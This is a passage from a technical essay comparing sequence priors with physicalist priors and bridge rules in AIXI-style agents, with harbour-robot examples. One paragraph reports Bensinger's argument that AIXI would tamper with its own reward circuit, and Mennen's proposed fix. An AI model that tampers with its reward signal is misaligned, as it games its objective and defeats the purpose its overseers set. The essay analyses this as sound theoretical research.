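Suppose each action sets a switch to 0 or 1, and the percept that follows always equals that bit. Wyeth and Hutter show that M can fail to learn even this rule. They use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that for some sequence of actions, M's probability for the correct percept doesn't converge to 1. It falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often, so M's total loss on the percepts grows without limit. The total loss of AIXI's mixture A never exceeds the few bits needed to describe the copying rule. So M's forecasts for percepts, given the actions, don't dominate A.

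M's regret bound still holds, but it covers actions and percepts together. Suppose it takes 10 bits to describe a hypothesis in which a fair coin chooses each action and the percept copies that action. This hypothesis loses exactly 1 bit per action and nothing on the percepts, so M's total loss over 1,000 actions is at most 1,010 bits. If M loses only 900 bits on the actions, the bound allows it to lose up to 110 bits on the percepts.

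Lattimore and his coauthors used M's own forecasts to choose the actions. The action sequence has to be uncomputable, because if a program chose the actions, it could also print the whole history, and M's total loss would be finite.

Normalizing M, so that no probability is missing, removes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized version learns every deterministic environment that a program can simulate and that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Normalizing doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of 0 and 1, so M must already have assigned the wrong percept a very low probability compared with the right one. Its forecasts were wrong because the rest of the probability was missing. On the death reading, M kept assigning a substantial probability to the file ending just after the robot set the switch.

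If the lamp copies the switch with probability 0.9, nobody knows whether the normalized version always learns this, though Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI's own actions would ever cause the failure either, since its policy may never produce a sequence as difficult as the adversary's. So their negative result shows only that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent would go wrong.

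### Actions the robot never takes

A regret bound on percepts gives little information about actions the robot never takes. Suppose the robot earns half a point each time it turns left, and it has two hypotheses about turning right. Under the first, its first right turn sends it off the quay, and it never earns anything again. Under the second, every right turn earns one point. If the first hypothesis takes 7 fewer bits to describe, it starts out 128 times as probable. Turning right then has an expected value of less than 0.01 points per turn, so the robot keeps turning left.

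Both hypotheses make the same predictions about left turns, so the odds are still 128 to 1 after a million of them. If right turns are in fact safe, the robot gives up half a point per turn forever without ever making a bad forecast. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves more generally that, for any deterministic policy in any environment, there are beliefs that make the policy look optimal and that experience never contradicts. The robot could occasionally pick a hypothesis at random and act on it, which would correct a false belief that right turns are dangerous but would destroy the robot if the belief were true.

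Applying M to the joint history adds another difficulty. Suppose the true hypothesis describes both the harbour and the robot's program, which always turns left. This hypothesis assigns probability 0 to a right turn. If the robot conditions on a right turn to predict what would follow, it eliminates the true hypothesis, and its forecast comes entirely from false ones. This problem doesn't arise with A, because A doesn't treat actions as evidence, so the true law of the harbour keeps its weight.

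Physicalists face the same difficulty if they are certain that the robot will turn left. The probability of any percept given a right turn is then 0/0. Q and S don't include a rule about what would have happened, so physicalists have to add one to get an answer, such as "change the motor signal and keep the laws".

Treating actions as evidence can also be reasonable. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely. On the first, the robot turns right 90% of the time and there is a lit beacon on the right. On the second, it turns right 10% of the time and the right side is dark. After a right turn, M's method gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.9, while A's leaves it at 0.5. M's method is right if the robot's builders programmed it to suit the harbour, and A's is right if the robot chose its direction by tossing a coin.

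Wyeth and Hutter describe a mixture that combines the two. Like M's, its hypotheses are distributions over whole histories, but only the percepts change their weights. It dominates both A and M's forecasts for percepts, so its regret against either stays below a fixed limit. They mention it as an aside and don't study an agent that uses it.

### Repairing the reduction with embedded agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis is a complete universe, which a program with an oracle generates as one string of actions and percepts. The agent predicts using a universal mixture over these universes. The mixture includes universes that contain the agent, so its forecasts converge to the truth even if it meets other agents of the same kind that are predicting it.

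This approach repairs the reduction by enlarging the class of distributions and extending the sequences to include actions. Each agent still has a single prior over sequences, and that prior dominates every distribution in its class. Forecasts for actions an agent never takes remain as unreliable as before, and the agents need an oracle that nobody can build.

The joint prior also has the advantage over A that it lets an agent treat its own decision as evidence about what a robot with the same program will do. Suppose the harbour contains a second robot with the same 100-bit program. Describing a universe with both robots requires specifying that program only once, so it takes about 100 bits less than describing a universe with two unrelated programs of that length. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation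 to mutual betrayal. An agent that is confident it is playing against its twin will cooperate, because it expects the twin to make the same choice.

### Kosoy's case for sets of distributions

Kosoy thinks a reasoner inside the world shouldn't use single distributions as its hypotheses. Such a reasoner can't have a complete description of something larger than itself, so none of its hypotheses will be exactly true. Kosoy therefore uses sets of distributions as hypotheses. For example, "each percept copies the preceding action" corresponds to the set of all distributions that obey this rule, with no probabilities assigned to the actions or to the members of the set. When making decisions, the agent judges each option by the member of the set under which that option does worst.

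A further reason Kosoy gives is that the theory developed with Appel needs a way to determine which computations the physical world carries out, and with ordinary distributions the answer is always roughly "all of them". For instance, the universe always counts as computing 2 + 2. Kosoy also argues that questions about what would follow each action have meaningful answers only if the agent leaves its own future behaviour open, without even assigning it probabilities. The embedded agents are an alternative to this last requirement, because they assign ordinary probabilities to their own actions.

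The argument from size isn't convincing if it is about the length of descriptions. A short program can generate an endless world, and a program can even contain its own description, as the liar does. The argument is much stronger if it is about computation. A robot can't simulate the whole harbour, itself included, faster than the harbour runs, so even with a correct short description, it can't work out everything the description implies. Reflective oracles avoid this problem only by assuming unlimited computation.

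Kosoy's approach doesn't allow the reduction, because a set of distributions doesn't provide a single P for M to dominate. But Kusum's results show that a single prior can still learn from incomplete hypotheses. Suppose a program can calculate bounds on the probability of the next bit, such as "between 0.8 and 0.9 when the robot faces the beacon", with bounds of 0 and 1 wherever the hypothesis makes no prediction. Kusum proves that R's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1 under every distribution that satisfies the bounds, even if an adversary chooses the robot's actions.

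The proof compares R with a corrected version of itself. Whenever R's forecast is outside the permitted range, the corrected version moves it to the nearest limit, so a forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.8. R is in its own class, so the corrected version is too, and R dominates it. If the limits take 150 bits to describe, including a constant, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 5,200. For a lamp that copies the switch with probability 0.9, both limits equal the exact probability, so R learns this random rule. Whether normalized M also learns it remains an open problem.

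For prediction, then, a single prior can do much of what Kosoy wants from sets, if an oracle is available. But the two approaches may still lead to different decisions, even after R has learned the rule, because an agent with a single prior weighs outcomes by their probabilities, while Kosoy's agent guards against the worst case its hypothesis allows.

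## What equal predictions leave undecided

Suppose the reduction succeeds completely. The physics and the bridge are computable, there is a single observer who only watches, and the sequence prior equals the induced distribution P exactly. The two forecasters then agree from the first bit, not just in the long run. The physicalist still has a distribution over physical worlds, which the other forecaster lacks.

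A physical prior with a bridge rule is a *joint distribution*, which gives a probability to each combination of a world u and a file o:

J(u, o) = Q(u) S(o|u).

Adding up J over all worlds gives P(o), and a sequence prior consists of P alone. To see how much the sum discards, take files of some fixed length and write J in the other order:

J(u, o) = P(o) R(u|o),

where R(u|o) is the probability of world u for someone who has seen the file o. If we keep P and replace R with any other way of assigning probabilities to worlds, we get another joint distribution with the same P. So P puts no constraint on R at all. The physicalists with the ordinary and the inverted sensor shared P, but after a first 1 their R gave the beacon a 0.9 and a 0.1 probability of having been lit.

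### Worlds that no observation can separate

Those two physicalists disagreed about something the camera was filming. Physicalists can disagree even more easily about things it never films. Suppose the camera has a clean lens and always faces the beacon, and three physicalists have different beliefs about a lamp behind the camera.

| Physicalist | Belief about the lamp behind the camera | Probability that it is lit when the camera records a 1 |
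|---|---|---|
| A | it shares a cable with the beacon | 1 |
| B | it runs on its own battery, which is flat with probability 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | there is no lamp | 0 |

All three have the same P, so if a fourth physicalist gives each of these beliefs a weight of 1/3, the weights are still 1/3 after a billion readings.

Hutter gives a larger example, in which one program runs every computable universe, doing a little of each in turn, and writes all the results into one string. An observer program then extracts our universe from that string and reads our observations off it. This pair of programs is only a constant number of bits longer than the ordinary pair, which consists of a program for our universe alone and an observer program. The longer pair describes infinitely many universes instead of one, but both pairs predict the same observations forever, so no experiment could distinguish them.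 Hutter ranks the theory with more universes slightly lower only because of the extra bits.

### When equal predictions do settle something

Equal predictions settle more if we restrict what counts as an explanation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two batches of observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for every link between the batches, so that once we know its value, seeing one batch doesn't help us predict the other. The paper proves that every variable Bob could use determines Alice's exactly when each batch on its own also determines Alice's.

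For example, suppose the beacon is either lit all night or dark all night, with equal probability, and each reading through a dirty lens is correct with probability 0.9. The batches are the first nine readings and the next nine. The majority of nine readings is wrong on fewer than one night in a thousand, so either batch nearly determines the beacon's state. The theorem allows for small errors, so Bob's variable must nearly determine the state too, although he might swap the names "lit" and "dark".

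The condition is necessary because Bob could otherwise use the first batch as his hidden variable. Suppose Alice explains 2,000 coin flips by the coin's exact bias, and Bob explains them by the first 1,000 flips. Their predictions can agree perfectly, but 1,000 flips give only an estimate of the bias, so Bob's variable doesn't determine Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that different minds often arrive at similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a few examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This is good evidence that the problem is mild for things we observe repeatedly. But a variable that meets the condition is a function of the observations, so the guarantee covers only what the file records and does not extend to the lamp behind the camera.

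### The same M with different weights

M is a weighted mixture, but many sets of weights can give the same M, so we can't infer a unique set of beliefs about the world from M alone.

Suppose the mixture M gives a weight of 0.3 to a fair coin and 0.05 to each of two other laws. One law makes the first bit a 1, the other makes it a 0, and both leave the remaining bits to fair coin flips. A fair coin is an equal mixture of these two laws, so we can take 0.2 from the coin and give each law 0.1 more without changing M's value on any string.

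Suppose the first bit is a 1. With the original weights, the odds are 3 to 1 that it came up by chance. With the new weights, they are 3 to 1 that a law required it. The hypotheses make the same predictions about every later bit, so these odds never change. M is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how likely it is that a law required the 1.

Sterkenburg collects the general results in a representation theorem, by which universal computers fed with random bits give exactly the same universal priors as mixtures with computable weights. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* shows how to change the weights. The list of semimeasures includes mixtures of its own members, one of which gives the i-th member the weight 2<sup>−K(i)</sup>. We can divide the weight that M gives this mixture among the members in the same proportions without changing M.

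This also undermines an argument for preferring weights of 2<sup>−K(i)</sup>. Hutter called them optimal because no other weights that a program can approximate from below exceed them by more than a constant factor. But the paper proves that every universal prior has a representation whose weights share this property, so the property can't identify a best prior.

### Does a short program already contain a world?

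A defender of M might reply that the short programs in M already simulate worlds. The shortest program that prints a long file from the harbour probably simulates the harbour, and probably also the lamp behind the camera, since a law that holds everywhere is shorter than one with an exception for everything out of view. If so, a forecaster who wants to know about the lamp need only examine the program.

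The reply is plausible for a particular computer, but M doesn't determine the computer. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* proves that a computer that isn't universal can also turn coin flips into exactly M. Such a computer can use many long inputs in place of a short one. For example, 1,024 inputs of 20 bits have the same total probability as one input of 10 bits. For some strings, the shortest input can then be longer than on a given universal computer by an arbitrarily large amount. M's values therefore don't determine which programs are short.

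Even after we choose a computer and find the shortest program, we need a rule for which part of the program's computation counts as the world. Its memory might contain a grid of numbers, a clock, a stream of random bits and many intermediate results. In the grid, a 1 might stand for a lit lamp or a dark one. Another program of the same length might trace light backwards from the lens and never store the state of any lamp.

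A rule that takes a program's memory and returns "the lamp behind the camera is lit" is another bridge rule. It maps memory to lamps, while the original mapped lamps to pixels, and M supplies neither rule. Hutter's scheme answers part of the question by defining the world as the output of the first of his two programs. But as the apricot example showed, the total length of the two programs doesn't determine where the first should end and the second begin.

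### The observer's own origin

Kosoy and Appel object that a reasoner that starts from its own observations takes its existence for granted, so it can't favour a theory for explaining why the reasoner exists. Their example is evolution, which explains where we came from and also predicts that heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria.

Suppose one theory says that half of all harbours get a camera, and another says that only one in a thousand does. A physicalist who starts with equal weights and learns that a given harbour has a camera favours the first theory by 500 to 1. A forecaster who considers only what the camera records still gives the theories equal weight.

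This objection is weak as a claim about prediction. If the theories later disagree about the readings, the forecaster with equal weights can lose at most 1 bit more than the physicalist, because the forecaster already puts half the weight on the favoured theory. A sequence prior can also start with odds of 500 to 1, since conditioning on a camera's existence leaves P computable in this case.

The objection is stronger if it is about explanation. P gives probabilities only to what the camera records, so it doesn't cover a harbour without a camera. It can include the odds of 500 to 1 as a starting assumption, but not the reason for those odds.

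### Preferences about unobserved states

If a person's preferences depend only on what they observe, P is enough to work out how good a prospect is. If their preferences also depend on the world, they need the joint distribution:

expected value = Σ<sub>u,o</sub> J(u, o) V(u, o),

where V is the value of a world together with a file.

Suppose a harbourmaster wants the lamp behind the camera lit for ships on that side. A lit lamp is worth 10 coins, and a new battery costs 3. The camera has just recorded a 1. A's beliefs and B's give the same forecasts for the camera, but they lead to different decisions about the battery. Under A's beliefs, the lamp is already lit and the battery would be wasted, while under B's, the battery adds 5 coins of expected value, so it is worth buying.

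Bensinger objects that AIXI treats the world only as bookkeeping for its experiences. AIXI's reward is part of its input, so if it predicts that tampering with its reward circuit will produce more reward than improving the harbour, it will tamper. Bensinger grants that this is not a mistake by AIXI's own standards. The objection is therefore to the preferences Hutter gave AIXI, and an agent with the same preferences and a physical prior would tamper too.

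In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen proposes to change the preferences and keep the prior. The agent scores each plan by

Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−length(q)</sup> U(q, a),

where q runs over the environment programs that fit the observations so far, and a is the sequence of actions that the plan leads to if q generates the observations. U depends on everything that happens in the program, whether or not the agent observes it. Sticking a picture of a lit lamp over the lens gains the agent nothing if U counts only real lamps.

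Mennen concludes that this removes the danger of tampering, since U only has to compute what happens in the program and rate how desirable it is. But U also has to identify a lamp in the memory of an arbitrary program, so it must contain the missing rule, which the post doesn't supply.

The proposal also makes the agent depend on M's weights. Suppose two programs give the same observations whatever the agent does, but the lamp is lit in one and dark in the other. If the first is 10 bits shorter, the agent treats a lit lamp as 1,024 times as likely as a dark one, and no observation will change that. In another programming language, the second program might be 10 bits shorter. The choice of language adds only a limited number of bits to the total prediction loss, but it permanently affects the odds the agent gives to the lamp being lit.

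A further difficulty arises if the agent never stops acting. Suppose it earns 1 − 1/n for first pressing a button at step n and nothing for never pressing it. Waiting another step always looks better, so it never presses the button and earns nothing. Mennen avoids this by requiring that two plans have nearly the same value if they agree for long enough. This requirement also excludes some simple preferences, such as wanting the button to be pressed eventually.

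### Valuing computations

Kosoy and Appel reject preferences about physical states because each theory of physics describes those states in its own terms. An agent that wants paperclips may learn that the world consists of quantum fields. Someone could write a translation from fields to paperclips, but Kosoy and Appel point out that this would be another bridge rule, with all the usual problems.

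One proposal is that agents value the computations that physics carries out. A selfish agent cares which runs of its own program occur and with what inputs. An agent that wants diamonds first picks a physics in which "diamond" is defined, then cares which simulations of that physics the world carries out. The list of possible computations is the same under every physical theory, so an agent can keep its preferences about them when it changes its theory.

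This answers the question of which part of a world's working matters, but it has a serious drawback. In their theory, an outcome can never get worse because the world carries out more computations. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. For this agent, having neither experience must be the worst case, and having both must be the best. More generally, nothing can be worse than the destruction of everything, and creating another separate world can never do harm. Most people can imagine lives worse than no life, and Kosoy says that every known way to avoid the problem requires accepting something strange.

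### Hutter's spartan view

Some would say that the problem these proposals address does not exist. Hutter calls his theory of knowledge "spartan" and treats everything beyond the observation sequence as "imagination". His only philosophical assumption about observing is that we can agree on whether two finite strings are the same. He still assumes an objective world, but a stricter version would drop that assumption and represent only the observations.

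The stricter view handles many examples well. If the lamp behind the camera matters, it is usually because a ship may run aground. If one does, the harbourmaster's observation sequence will include the news. P covers that news, so a separate belief about the lamp is unnecessary.

The reply doesn't work for things people know they will never hear about. Someone who buys life insurance cares about what happens after their observations end. Most buyers would turn down a cheaper pill that made them falsely believe they were insured, so a defender of the strict view can't say that most buyers only want the comfort of being insured. The strict view is adequate for prediction, but it requires us to treat a common kind of preference as a confusion.

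Müller's theory also starts from one observer's string, but it allows for unobserved things. McQueen and Müller describe an observer whose experiences follow a simple computable world W. To predict what a friend will see, the observer uses W again with a different pointer. If W makes it almost certain that the observer will see the friend watch the sun rise, the observer expects the friend to see the sun rise too. If the friend's own chances agree with this, the two inhabit the same world in a probabilistic sense. So even this theory uses a world and a bridge to answer a question about someone else's experience.

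### Do the priors differ only in what one can value?

Setting aside the separate problem of actions never taken, two joint distributions that share the same P recommend the same decisions to anyone who cares only about their own observations. Any practical difference between them then has to come from preferences about the world. So it is partly right to say that the two kinds of prior differ only in what they let us value.

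But the slogan suggests a difference in preferences, and the harbourmaster's preferences were the same throughout. A belief about the lamp changed the decision about the battery. Someone who uses a sequence prior can still value the lamp. A harbourmaster who uses P can add A's rule R, and then has A's joint distribution and makes A's decisions.

Selfish agents are also a complicated case. Kosoy and Appel show that a selfish agent's version of their theory amounts to an unusual prior over actions and observations. A universal prior can learn it, but its description includes the agent's own program. If that program takes a million bits, the limit on regret is also about a million bits.

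A sequence prior therefore lacks R. The physicalist has an R, but no observation could show that it is better than another R with the same P. A's confidence in the shared cable may rest on seeing a hundred other lamps that all share cables, and on assuming that places out of view follow the same laws. Almost everyone makes that assumption, and it comes from Q.
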